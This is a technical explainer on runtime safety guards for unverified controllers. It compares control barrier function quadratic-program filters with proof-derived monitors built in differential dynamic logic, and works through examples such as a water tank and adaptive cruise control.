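# Control barrier function safety filters compared with monitors derived from differential dynamic logic proofs

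## Guarding a controller that has not been verified

A runtime guard is a small program that sits between a controller and the actuators it drives, such as motors, valves or control surfaces. The controller may be a neural network, a large body of conventional software or a person. The guard checks each proposed command before it reaches the actuators, passing harmless commands unchanged and replacing dangerous ones. Engineers use such guards when they cannot prove the controller safe but can prove that the machine stays out of danger as long as the guard works.

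A control barrier function filter, a design from control theory, guards an unverified controller by adjusting a dangerous command just enough to make it safe. A second design, from theorem proving, is a monitor derived from a proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations. The monitor accepts or rejects the command, and a fallback takes over after a rejection. Both designs offer mathematical guarantees that depend on a model of the machine.

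### Why the network itself resists proof

The direct approach would be to prove that the network never issues a dangerous command in any situation it can meet. Nothing rules this out in principle, because a trained network is an explicit formula. But Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying even an isolated network is NP-complete. This means that no known method avoids running times that explode in the worst case as networks grow. Verifying a controller is harder still, because each command changes the situation it must respond to next.

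Verification tools mostly handle this loop with reachability analysis. The tool starts from a set of initial states, such as a box, and computes a set guaranteed to contain every command the network could issue there. It then computes a set guaranteed to contain every state those commands could lead to by the next control step, and repeats. The sets are slightly too large because computing exact ones is infeasible, and the excess accumulates from step to step. If the final set overlaps the forbidden region, the analysis is inconclusive because the overlap may consist entirely of excess. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools often had large errors of this kind.

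The 2026 round of the yearly comparison that Sasaki and colleagues describe gives an idea of what current tools can verify. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, with networks of at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. In one benchmark, a quadrotor with 12 state variables must reach a given altitude within five seconds. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour, after cutting the starting region into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting region a hundred times narrower in each direction. In another benchmark, a spacecraft must obey a distance-dependent speed limit for 40 seconds while docking. Simulations look well behaved, but no tool has proved that the spacecraft obeys the limit from the full starting region.

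Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) presented a new solver in *Closing the Loop* and tested it on a discrete-time version of the previous year's suite. It certified six of the eight instances whose specifications hold, more than any rival solver, but none of the solvers could settle the quadrotor or the docking problem. They call scalability "the central obstacle". A successful proof covers only one set of weights, one starting region and a few seconds of operation, and retraining the network invalidates it.

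### Simple software in charge of complicated software

The idea of guarding an unverified controller predates the current interest in neural networks. Sha explains it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose that engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then check in one pass that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead. The output is always sorted, whatever the fast program contains, and would be even if a person took the fast program's place.

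A steering command is harder to mark right or wrong, so Sha proposes judging it by its consequence. In this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, the guard allows a command if it leads to a state from which a simple, trusted controller can still recover. If the command might lead to any other state, the guard rejects it and the trusted controller acts. In *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) used the architecture to introduce new control software while a system was running, and demonstrated this on a chemical vapour deposition process. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 follows the same principle, in that its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the long-proven control laws of the 747, can handle.

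The untrusted part can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Without modelling what a pilot might do, the system projects the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and intervenes when that path, with a margin, meets the terrain.

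A safety argument can therefore rest on a small guard. The guard's proof covers every command that could arrive, so it does not depend on how the controller works. A larger network does not make the proof harder, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers need not repeat it when they change the controller. Sha lists what someone must verify instead: that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the guard or the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite those faults. A guard also protects only against the dangers that its designers wrote down. It cannot make a bad controller useful, and Hobbs and colleagues do not regard it as a substitute for some prior confidence in the controller.

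### A water tank and the terms it illustrates

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses the example of a water tank simple enough to work through by hand. A digital controller measures the water level and sets the flow through an inlet and an outlet. The tank must never overflow.

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how it will evolve. For the tank one number is enough, the level x. The *input* is what the controller can choose, here the net flow f, positive for filling and negative for draining. A *differential equation* links the two by giving the rate of change of the state, written with a prime:

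x' = f

The level x is in litres and the flow f is in litres per second, so a flow of 0.5 raises the level by half a litre each second. The equation leaves out, among other things, the effect of the water level on the flow. The pipes can supply or drain at most one litre per second, so the *actuator limits*, the bounds on what the hardware can deliver, are −1 ≤ f ≤ 1. An input within these limits is *admissible*. The controller makes a new decision at least every ε seconds, where ε is the *sampling period*, and the flow stays constant between decisions. The level must satisfy 0 ≤ x ≤ m, where m is the maximum level.

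Much of the theory of barrier functions concerns systems in *control-affine form*:

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

Here u is the input. The drift f(x), which is separate from the tank's flow f, describes how the system changes when the input is zero. The factor g(x) describes how strongly the input acts in each state. The input may multiply g(x) but may not appear squared or inside a sine. This helps a filter because conditions on the rate of change are then linear in u. In the tank, the drift is zero, g(x) is 1 and u is the flow.

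Drift makes most real systems less forgiving. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, uses the example of an inverted pendulum, a 2 kg mass on a one-metre rod, which must stay within 0.3 radians of upright. Gravity causes the drift, and the motor at the base can exert at most 3 newton metres of torque. Beyond about 0.15 radians, the torque from gravity exceeds that limit. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians therefore meets the requirement now but will soon violate it, whatever the controller does.

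A guard therefore needs a target stricter than "no violation yet". Its designer chooses a function h of the state and defines the *safe set* as all states with h(x) ≥ 0. For overflow in the tank, h can be the room left below the brim, h(x) = m − x. A set is *invariant* under a given controller if the state, once inside, never leaves. The levels from 0 to m are invariant under a controller that keeps the flow at zero, but not under one that always fills. A set is *control invariant* if, from each of its states, some admissible input keeps the system inside. Control invariance depends on the plant and its actuators, and a guard can succeed only if the safe set has this property.

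The tank can stay within its limits from any allowed level, because shutting both valves holds the level constant. A vehicle approaching a wall may already be moving too fast to stop. Hobbs and colleagues work out the case in which the largest possible deceleration is 1, where a collision is inevitable if the speed exceeds √(2d) at distance d from the wall. The safe set has to exclude all the faster states, even those in which the vehicle is still some way from the wall.

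### Why checking the level comes too late

The simplest guard for the tank would measure the level x at each decision and intervene if x > m. Mitsch and Platzer reject this monitor as unsafe because it reacts only after the tank has overflowed. Suppose the tank holds m = 10 litres, the controller acts every half second, and the level is 9.8 litres. The check passes because x ≤ m, so the guard allows the controller to choose the full inflow of 1 litre per second. The tank starts to overflow 0.2 seconds later, and by the next decision the level would have reached 10.3 litres.

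What the guard should have examined is the command together with the state, over the whole time until the next decision. At flow f the level after ε seconds is x + fε. This stays at or below m exactly when

f ≤ (m − x)/ε

In the example, the bound is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 litres per second. It falls to zero at the brim. Far below the brim, it exceeds 1 litre per second, so only the actuator limit matters.

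A guard that enforces the bound prevents the tank from ever overflowing, even if the controller is a large network or a random number generator. Suppose the level x is at most m when the controller decides. At any time t before the next decision, with t ≤ ε, the level is x + ft, which is at most x + (m − x)t/ε and therefore at most m. The next decision also starts from a level of at most m, so the same argument applies again.

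In the tank, a late reaction causes at most a small spill, because closing the valves stops the rise at once. A late reaction is more serious in systems with momentum. Wabersich and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering departs from the curve of the road for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be unable to avoid leaving it.

### The filter and the monitor

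A control barrier function filter limits how fast the state may approach the edge of the safe set. The filter tightens this limit as the remaining room, measured by h, decreases, so the state can reach the edge without crossing it. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every relevant state, at least one admissible input respects the limit. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program to find the admissible input within the limit that is nearest to the proposed command. For the tank at 9.8 litres, one reasonable setting would reduce a proposed inflow of 1 litre per second to 0.4 and leave a proposed outflow unchanged.

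A proof-derived monitor starts from a model of the plant and controller together, written in differential dynamic logic. The modelled controller permits any flow within the bound above, and such a permissive model is called a *control envelope*. With the theorem prover KeYmaera X, an engineer proves that no run of the model ever overflows the tank. ModelPlex, the method of Mitsch and Platzer, then derives from the model an arithmetic formula over measured values, along with a proof that the formula is correct. At runtime the guard evaluates the formula for the current level and the proposed flow. An inflow of 1 at 9.8 litres fails the test, so the guard replaces it with a fallback, such as closing both valves. Another ModelPlex formula compares successive measurements with the model, which can reveal a stuck valve when the level changes in a way the commanded flow does not explain.

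The filter and the monitor differ most visibly in how they treat a bad command. The filter still fills the tank, but more slowly, while the monitor's fallback may stop filling it altogether. The better choice depends on how abrupt the fallback is and how often the controller triggers it.

Each guard relies on a certificate, the mathematical object that supports its guarantee. For the filter this is the function h, and for the monitor it is the proved model. Finding the certificate takes a minute for the tank but can be most of the work for a walking robot or an aircraft, so its source matters as much as the program that uses it. It also matters who or what checked the certificate. A theorem prover accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. A barrier function may instead have been checked by a person on paper or tested by a numerical solver, or nobody may have established that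 the actuators can always meet the condition it imposes.

Both methods must also account for the time between control decisions. The tank's bound contains ε because the flow cannot change during that time. The usual barrier condition constrains rates of change at each instant. If a computer enforces it only at intervals, a further argument is needed to show that the system stays safe in between. The monitor's model already includes the interval, but this helps only if the real controller keeps to it.

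Both guards also depend on an accurate model of the system. Wabersich and colleagues count building and verifying accurate models among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller, and Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" when a system departs from its model. If the tank's pump delivers just a tenth more than commanded, a permitted command of 0.4 litres per second raises the level from 9.8 to 10.02 litres in half a second, and the tank overflows even though the guard met every condition of its proof.

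## The barrier condition and the quadratic program that enforces it

A control barrier function filter enforces one inequality, which limits how fast h, the function that defines the safe set, may decrease. Researchers arrived at it over about seventy years, after simpler conditions proved either awkward to compute with or too strict to be useful.

### From the boundary to the whole safe set

In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given set. Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, put his German paper into English. In its modern form, the result concerns a system x' = f(x) with no input left to choose and the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0. By the chain rule, h changes along a trajectory at the rate

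h' = ∇h(x) · f(x)

The gradient ∇h is the vector of partial derivatives of h, and it points in the direction in which h rises fastest. If the gradient is nonzero everywhere on the boundary, where h = 0, then the set is invariant exactly when h' ≥ 0 at every boundary state. This means that motion at the boundary must point inward or along the boundary. The test doesn't require solving the differential equation, and it places no condition on the interior.

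The idea returned in work on verifying hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed looking for a function B that is positive at every unsafe state, is zero or negative at every starting state, and does not increase wherever B = 0. A trajectory from a starting state to an unsafe one would have to rise through B = 0, which the last property is meant to prevent. Such a function, called a *barrier certificate*, removes the need to compute reachable sets. With B = −h, the last property is Nagumo's test.

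Finding B is harder than using it. Prajna and Jadbabaie point out that the functions with these three properties do not form a convex set. The average of two certificates need not be a certificate, so efficient convex optimisation methods do not apply directly. They therefore offer a stricter alternative in which B must not increase anywhere. Those functions form a convex set that a computer can search directly, but the method proves fewer systems safe.

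Wieland and Allgöwer extended the certificate to systems with an input in 2007 and introduced the name control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions* that this first definition in effect required an input that achieves h' ≥ 0, which is more than safety needs. In the water tank, h(x) = m − x is the room left below the brim and h' = −f, so requiring h' ≥ 0 at every level means f ≤ 0. A guard built on this condition would let the tank drain but never fill, even with one litre in a tank of ten. If h can never fall, the state can never move closer to the edge, and once it is inside any smaller set of the form h ≥ c, it can never leave.

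A guard that enforces the condition only at the edge of the safe set does nothing until h reaches zero and then has to change the command abruptly, which can make the actuators chatter.

In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada found a condition between the two, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*. They used a function B that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, such as B = 1/h, and required only that

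B' ≤ γ/B

for some positive constant γ. Far from the edge B is small, so γ/B is large and B may grow quickly. Close to the edge the permitted growth shrinks towards zero. Substituting B = 1/h turns the condition into h' ≥ −γh³, which shows that h may now fall, though ever more slowly as it approaches zero.

A function with infinite values is awkward for an embedded computer, and 1/h is no guide once a disturbance has pushed the state outside the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, therefore also developed a version that uses h itself:

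h' ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The older kind of barrier function is called *reciprocal* and the newer kind *zeroing*, because h is zero at the edge of the safe set. The special case h' ≥ −h had appeared earlier in viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within constraints.

Suppose α multiplies h by 0.5 per second. When h is 2, it may fall by up to 1 per second. When h is 0.2, the limit is 0.1 per second, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. If h is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so h must rise. Wabersich and colleagues compare the effect inside the safe set to braking, since the state may approach the edge but must slow down on the way.

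### Why the inequality keeps the state inside

For the common case in which α is a positive constant, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that h' ≥ −αh holds at every moment along a trajectory. Multiply h by a growing exponential and call the product q:

q(t) = e^(αt) h(t)

The product rule gives

q' = e^(αt) (h' + αh)

The exponential is positive, and the bracket is at least zero by assumption, so q never decreases. At time zero q equals h(0). Hence q(t) ≥ h(0) at every later time, and dividing by the exponential gives

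h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

If the trajectory starts inside the safe set, h(0) is at least zero, and h(t) stays at least zero for as long as the trajectory continues. If h(0) is positive, h(t) also stays positive. With α = 0.5 per second, h takes at least about 1.4 seconds to halve, and after 4.6 seconds it is still at least a tenth of h(0).

When h(0) is negative, the bound forces the shortfall to shrink at least as fast as e^(−αt), so a state that noise or a modelling error has pushed out of the safe set moves back towards it. This recovery requires that the actuators can also satisfy the inequality outside the safe set.

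When α is a function instead of a constant, the argument uses the solution y of the one-dimensional equation y' = −α(y), started at the same value as h. This solution decreases towards zero without crossing it. Since h never falls faster than y would from the same value, h cannot drop below y. Textbooks call this the comparison lemma. Nagumo's 1942 paper already has a section on comparing a system of equations with a single equation.

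### What the theorem requires

The proof assumes that the inequality holds, and somebody has to choose commands that make it hold. For a control-affine system x' = f(x) + g(x)u, the chain rule splits the rate of change of h into two parts:

h' = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u

The term L_f h stands for ∇h · f and is the rate at which h would change if the input were zero. The term L_g h stands for ∇h · g. It has one entry per actuator, which gives the effect of one unit of that input on h'. A function h is a *control barrier function* if there is a suitable α such that, at every state in a region containing the safe set, at least one admissible input u satisfies

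L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x))

The main theorem in the 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues also requires that the gradient of h not vanish anywhere on the boundary of the safe set and that the controller be Lipschitz continuous. Under these conditions, a controller whose commands always satisfy the inequality keeps the safe set invariant and makes it attract nearby states outside it.

Lipschitz continuity means that the command changes at most in proportion to the change in the state, which rules out jumps and infinitely steep responses. It guarantees that the differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting state, at least for some time. The 2017 paper by Ames and colleagues adds that the safety guarantee lasts only as long as the solution exists. The theorem does not rule out a quantity that h does not depend on growing without bound in finite time.

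The tank example shows why the condition on the gradient is needed. The function h(x) = (m − x)³ is non-negative for exactly the same levels as m − x, so it describes the same safe set. Its derivative with respect to x is −3(m − x)², which is zero when the tank is full. There h' = 0 whatever the flow, so Nagumo's test, applied without checking the gradient, accepts full inflow into a full tank.

The same function, B = (x − m)³, is a counterexample to the first theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie, which lacks this hypothesis. For a tank that starts at least one litre below the brim and fills at a constant one litre per second, B has all three properties of a barrier certificate, yet the tank overflows. Their stricter alternative does not admit this B, because B increases at every level except x = m. The 2017 paper's proof relies on Nagumo's theorem, but the paper did not state the condition either,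 as the 2019 overview acknowledges.

The comparison proof does not use the gradient, so Wabersich and colleagues omit the condition on it. But they require the inequality at every state, outside the safe set as well as inside. If it held only inside, a state could cross the boundary at a point where the gradient vanishes, and the inequality would no longer apply.

### The converse

The theorem has a converse for compact (closed and bounded) safe sets. If some controller keeps such a set invariant, and the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary, then h is a control barrier function on that set. Ames and colleagues prove this by constructing α. For each r, they find the fastest rate at which h falls under the given controller among all states with h between 0 and r. This rate is finite because the set is compact. As r shrinks to zero, only boundary states remain, and by Nagumo's theorem,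 h does not fall there. A strictly increasing function that starts at zero and lies above all these rates serves as α.

They also show that the result can fail for unbounded sets. Their example has two state variables, with

x₁' = −x₂/2
x₂' = 1 − x₁³

and h = x₂ − x₁². Working out the derivative gives h' = x₁h + 1. On the boundary h' is 1, so the set is invariant. At any fixed positive value of h, however, x₁ can be as negative as one likes, and h then falls as fast as one likes. No function α of h alone can bound that rate.

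For a bounded safe set, then, finding a control barrier function amounts to finding a control invariant set. The inequality sacrifices no generality, because it holds for some α on any bounded set that a well-behaved controller can keep the system inside. But it does not help find the set. The difficulty lies in choosing h, and *Designing Control Barrier Functions* (2025) still describes the systematic design of these functions as an open problem.

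### One cycle of the filter

Once the designer has h and α, the filter repeats the same short calculation at every control step. Write p for the proposed command. The filter first measures the state x. It then evaluates h and its gradient at x, together with the model terms f(x) and g(x), and multiplies them to get L_f h and L_g h. All of these are now plain numbers, and the only unknown left is the command u. The barrier condition has become one linear inequality in u, which divides the space of possible commands into a permitted half and a forbidden half. The filter solves

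minimise ½‖u − p‖²
subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x))

and sends the resulting u to the actuators.

The cost is the squared distance from the proposed command, and the constraint is linear in the command because the system is control-affine, so this is a quadratic program. Nonlinearity in f, g and h does not complicate the optimisation, since the filter evaluates them at a known state beforehand. Quadratic programs of this kind have a single best solution, which standard solvers find quickly. Ames and colleagues report that related controllers ran at 200 to 1,000 cycles per second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars. The filter is now an ordinary software feature, which MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions* documents for the 2026 release of Simulink Control Design.

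With one barrier and no actuator limits, the program does not even need a solver. Let a stand for L_g h, written as a vector, and compute the margin by which the proposed command satisfies the condition:

s = L_f h + a · p + α(h)

If s is zero or positive, the proposed command is already permitted, and the filter passes it on unchanged. If s is negative, the nearest permitted command lies on the line or plane that separates the two halves, and the shortest way there is perpendicular to it. That direction is a, so the answer has the form u = p + λa for some number λ. Requiring this u to satisfy the condition with equality gives

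s + λ‖a‖² = 0

and therefore λ = −s/‖a‖². Any other command on the dividing plane differs from this one by a sideways step at right angles to a, which by Pythagoras can only add to the distance. Both cases fit into one formula:

u = p + max(0, −s) a / ‖a‖²

The formula fails when a is zero, because the input then has no immediate effect on h' and no command can change whether the condition holds. If a is zero at every state, as for a position limit on a machine whose motors control acceleration, h has a relative degree above one and the designer needs a different construction.

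A robot moving on a flat floor illustrates the correction with more than one actuator. The command is the robot's velocity, and a round pillar of radius 1 stands at the origin. The function h = x₁² + x₂² − 1 is positive outside the pillar. At the position (2, 0), h is 3 and a is (4, 0), so with α = 1 the condition is 4u₁ ≥ −3. If the controller proposes (−2, 1), which moves the robot quickly towards the pillar and also sideways, the margin s is −8 + 3 = −5. The correction is therefore 5/16 of (4, 0), or (1.25, 0). The filter outputs (−0.75, 1), which slows the approach and keeps the sideways motion unchanged.

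The filter minimises the correction at each instant, but this does not necessarily minimise the total correction over a whole run. Wabersich and colleagues compare practical filters with an ideal one that minimises the total and is given all future commands. In their pendulum example, the proposed torque is the maximum the motor allows, first in one direction and then in the other, for six seconds. The ideal filter overrides it early on and can apply every proposed command unchanged from 1.8 seconds onwards. A filter that receives only the present command cannot choose a larger correction now to avoid later ones.

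### The tank

For the tank, the drift is zero and h = m − x, so L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1. The barrier condition −f ≥ −α(m − x) becomes

f ≤ α(m − x)

Take a tank with m = 1 litre that is half full, so x = 0.5, and let α = 0.5 per second. The largest permitted inflow is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 litres per second. If the controller proposes 0.8, the margin s is −0.8 + 0.25 = −0.55, and the formula gives

u = 0.8 + 0.55 × (−1) = 0.25

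The filter therefore outputs 0.25. If the controller keeps commanding 0.8, the filter keeps reducing it, and the room below the brim shrinks as 0.5e^(−0.5t), so the level never reaches the brim. After two seconds 0.18 litres of room remain, and after ten seconds about 0.003.

The constant α determines how early the filter intervenes. At α = 0.5, the filter would reduce an inflow of 0.8 at every level, even in an empty tank. At α = 4, it would leave that inflow unchanged until the tank was 80 per cent full and then reduce it more steeply. Both settings are safe if the filter acts continuously. The earlier bound for a digital controller, f ≤ (m − x)/ε, is the same condition with α = 1/ε. A larger α would let the tank overflow between decisions.

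### Actuator limits and several barriers

Actuator limits enter the program as further linear inequalities. The tank's valves, for example, add −1 ≤ f ≤ 1. A second safety requirement adds another barrier. To keep the level from falling below zero, the designer can use h₂ = x, which gives f ≥ −αx. The solver then looks for the nearest command that satisfies every inequality.

Several barriers can also encode a single task. Ames and colleagues describe simulations in which the two-legged robot DURUS walks across stepping stones. One barrier keeps the swinging foot inside a large circle and another keeps it outside a smaller one. The space between the circles forms a curved path that ends on the next stone.

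With more constraints, there may be no command that satisfies them all. The tank is never in this position, because zero flow meets both barriers and the valve limits at every permitted level. Suppose, however, that rainwater also enters at 1.2 litres per second, while the outlet can remove only 1. The condition becomes

f ≤ α(m − x) − 1.2

and the lowest flow available is −1. With m = 1 and α = 0.5, no admissible command satisfies the condition once the level exceeds 0.6 litres. The program is then *infeasible*. Raising α to 5 postpones the failure to 0.96 litres but cannot prevent it, because the tank is bound to overflow. In the language of the definition, m − x was a candidate that is not valid for this plant.

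A valid control barrier function rules out this failure when it is the only barrier, because validity means that some admissible command always satisfies its condition. Several valid barriers together can still leave no admissible command. For example, a barrier for the vehicle ahead may require a car to brake at 3 m/s² or more, while a barrier for the vehicle behind permits at most 2 m/s². Panja (2024), in *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions*, lists conflicts among barriers, other constraints and input limits as causes of infeasibility, along with the designer's choice of α.

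Actuator limits also make it harder to apply the safety theorem, which requires a Lipschitz continuous controller. Here the controller is the solution of an optimisation problem. Ames and colleagues prove that this solution is Lipschitz continuous when the program has no input limits, but they note that the proof does not extend to the program with limits. Wabersich and colleagues address regularity by strengthening the definition slightly, requiring that at every state some admissible input satisfies the barrier condition with strict inequality.

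### Adding a goal as a soft constraint

The filter needs a proposed command to stay close to. In the cruise control problem of their 2014 and 2017 papers, Ames and his co-authors had no separate controller to supply one. They put the goal into the quadratic program itself, using a *control Lyapunov function*. This function V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and some input always makes it shrink at a required rate, for example V' ≤ −cV with a positive constant c. For a car that should travel at speed v_d, V can be (v − v_d)², the squared error in speed.

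Like the barrier condition, this condition is linear in the input, so both fit into the same program. They may conflict, as when the desired speed is higher than that of the car ahead. The program therefore includes an extra variable δ that relaxes the goal but not the barrier:

minimise ½uᵀHu + wδ²
subject to V' ≤ −cV + δ
and h' ≥ −α(h)

The matrix H penalizes the use of each actuator, and the weight w sets the penalty for falling short of the goal. If the two conditions are compatible, suitable weights keep δ close to zero. If they conflict, δ grows and the car slows below its target speed while the barrier condition remains enforced. An earlier method by Romdlony and Jayawardhana, which combined the two functions in a single control law, works only when both objectives can be met together.

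Without actuator limits, the relaxed program has a solution whenever L_g h is nonzero, and Ames and colleagues give an explicit formula for the solution. Even if the program has a solution at every step, the system can come to rest at an unwanted equilibrium before it reaches its goal.

### The cruise control simulation

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an open road and slows down behind a slower vehicle. The simulation in the 2017 paper by Ames and colleagues uses three state variables: the speed v of the controlled car, the speed v_L of the car ahead, and the distance D between them. The controlled car has a mass of 1,650 kg, and the input is the force at its wheels. Rolling resistance and air drag total 0.1 + 5v + 0.25v² newtons, with v in metres per second. The controlled car starts at 18 m/s, 150 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, and its desired speed is 22 m/s.

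The safety requirement is a gap of at least 1.8 seconds, which corresponds to the drivers' rule of keeping half the speedometer reading, in metres. This gives

h = D − 1.8v

At the start h is 150 − 32.4 = 117.6 metres. Since D changes at the rate v_L − v, the barrier condition in its zeroing form with a constant α limits the acceleration of the car:

v' ≤ (αh + v_L − v)/1.8

The car may accelerate freely while the gap is large. As h shrinks, the bound tightens, and once the bound becomes negative, the car must brake. The first simulation used the reciprocal form of the condition, which tightens in a similar way.

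In that first run, the wheel force had no limit. The car reached its desired speed when the road ahead allowed it and otherwise settled to the lead car's speed. The gap never fell below 1.8 seconds, but the accelerations went beyond what passengers find comfortable. This h can require hard braking. If the car reaches the edge of the safe set at 22 m/s behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, the condition requires a deceleration of 12/1.8, or about 6.7 m/s².

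For the second run, Ames and colleagues limited both acceleration and braking to a quarter of gravity, about 2.5 m/s², or a wheel force of roughly 4,050 newtons. They replaced h with two alternatives that account for the braking distance under this limit. One describes the largest safe set compatible with the limit when drag is ignored, and the other is a simpler, more cautious approximation. With either function, the car gained speed more slowly and started braking earlier than before, and with the cautious one it also kept a longer gap. In all cases the gap and the wheel force stayed within their limits.

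They then repeated the second run with the zeroing form of both functions. Every constraint held again, and the wheel force varied more smoothly. They suspect the reciprocal form makes the force less smooth because its values change more and more steeply toward the edge of the safe set.

A lane-keeping simulation in the same paper is closer to a safety filter because the program has an ordinary steering controller to follow. The car travels along a curved road at 27.7 m/s, about 100 km/h. The lane is 12 feet wide and the car 6 feet wide, so the car's centre may stray at most 3 feet, or 0.9 metres, from the middle of the lane. Its lateral acceleration may not exceed 0.3 times gravity. The program stays as close to the steering controller's command as these two limits allow, and the car stayed within both limits in the simulation.

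The simulated vehicles obey the same equations that the quadratic programs use to compute their constraints. The simulations therefore confirm that the method can reconcile a goal, a safety requirement and an actuator limit when the model is exact, but they do not test how much model error it tolerates. They also used conventional, hand-designed controllers, which rarely propose the erratic commands that an untrained network might.

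## Monitors derived from a differential dynamic logic proof

A proof-derived monitor gets its constraint from a verified model of the whole control loop, whereas a control barrier function filter gets its constraint from a function h and the equations of the plant. The verified model is written as a short program that covers the controller's options, the physics and the timing.

### The tank as a hybrid program

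In differential dynamic logic (dL), such a model is a *hybrid program*, written in the following notation:

| Notation | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of e |
| x := * | gives x any real value |
| ?F | continues if F is true, otherwise aborts the run |
| {x' = e & F} | lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time during which F stays true |
| a; b | runs a, then b |
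| a ∪ b | runs either a or b |
| a* | runs a any number of times, including zero |

Mitsch and Platzer build the tank model in stages. They start with two valves, each of which the controller may open or close:

(v_in := 1 ∪ v_in := 0); (v_out := 1 ∪ v_out := 0)

Only the resulting flow matters for overflow, so they replace the valves by a single number f between −1 and 1:

f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ 1)

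The water then follows {x' = f & x ≥ 0}. The condition after the ampersand is the *evolution domain*, and here it records that a tank cannot hold less than nothing. Since a differential equation in a hybrid program has no fixed duration, nothing so far forces the controller to act again. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a clock t, which starts from zero at each decision and may not pass ε. They also tighten the test so that the tank cannot fill up before the next decision. The finished model repeats a controller step and a plant step:

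(ctrl; plant)*

Here ctrl stands for

f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)

and plant, in which ∧ means "and", stands for

t := 0; {x' = f, t' = 1 & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}

The program chooses any flow, abandons the run unless the flow is within the bounds, resets the clock, lets the water move for at most ε seconds, and repeats. It no longer includes the upper valve limit of 1 because the proof does not require that limit.

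The choice and the test together form the control envelope. The proof covers every flow that passes the test. A model with the fixed rule f := (m − x)/(2ε) would be just as safe, but a monitor derived from it would reject any other flow.

Everything in the evolution domain is an assumption. The controller does nothing to prevent negative levels; the model simply excludes them. If running dry would damage a pump, the engineer would need a stricter lower bound in the test, much as a filter would need the second barrier h₂ = x. Likewise, t ≤ ε excludes late decisions from the model, so the proof does not cover a computer that misses its deadline.

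### The safety formula and its proof

dL extends ordinary arithmetic with two operators that refer to programs. The *box* formula [a]P is true in a state if P holds after every run of the program a from that state. The *diamond* formula ⟨a⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run. With the box, the safety of the tank becomes

φ → [α*]ψ

Here α names a program, one cycle of the tank model, and is unrelated to the α that limits how fast a barrier function may fall. The precondition φ is 0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0, and the safety condition ψ is 0 ≤ x ≤ m. The formula means that if the level starts between zero and the maximum, and the sampling period is positive, then the level is between zero and the maximum after any number of control cycles, whichever permitted flows the controller chooses. The differential equation may stop at any moment up to ε, so the formula also covers the times between decisions.

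Because the cycle can repeat without limit, the proof proceeds by induction. The engineer supplies a loop invariant J and proves three formulas:

φ → J
J → [α]J
J → ψ

J must hold at the start, survive one cycle and imply safety. It then holds after any number of cycles, and so does ψ.

For the tank, J can be 0 ≤ x ≤ m, which makes the formulas φ → J and J → ψ immediate. The proof that a cycle preserves J uses the rules of dL to replace the arbitrary choice of f with "for all f", the test with an assumption, and the differential equation with its solution x + ft. The remaining step is to show by arithmetic that x + ft lies between 0 and m for every permitted f and every t from 0 to ε, given that the level has not gone below zero. The same calculation originally justified the tank's bound.

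Quantifier elimination can automatically decide statements in real arithmetic. The theorem prover KeYmaera X has a small core that protects the soundness of its proofs. According to its release notes, it relies on external solvers for real arithmetic. The notes recommend Mathematica and list the built-in solver Z3 as a less capable alternative.

In most systems, J has to be stronger than the safety condition. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, verified a published set of rules for self-driving cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For two cars in one lane, safety means only that the rear car never passes the position of the front car. The invariant J also requires that the rear car would still stop behind the front car if the rear car braked at its guaranteed minimum rate and the front car braked as hard as it could. J thus has the same role as a filter's safe set.

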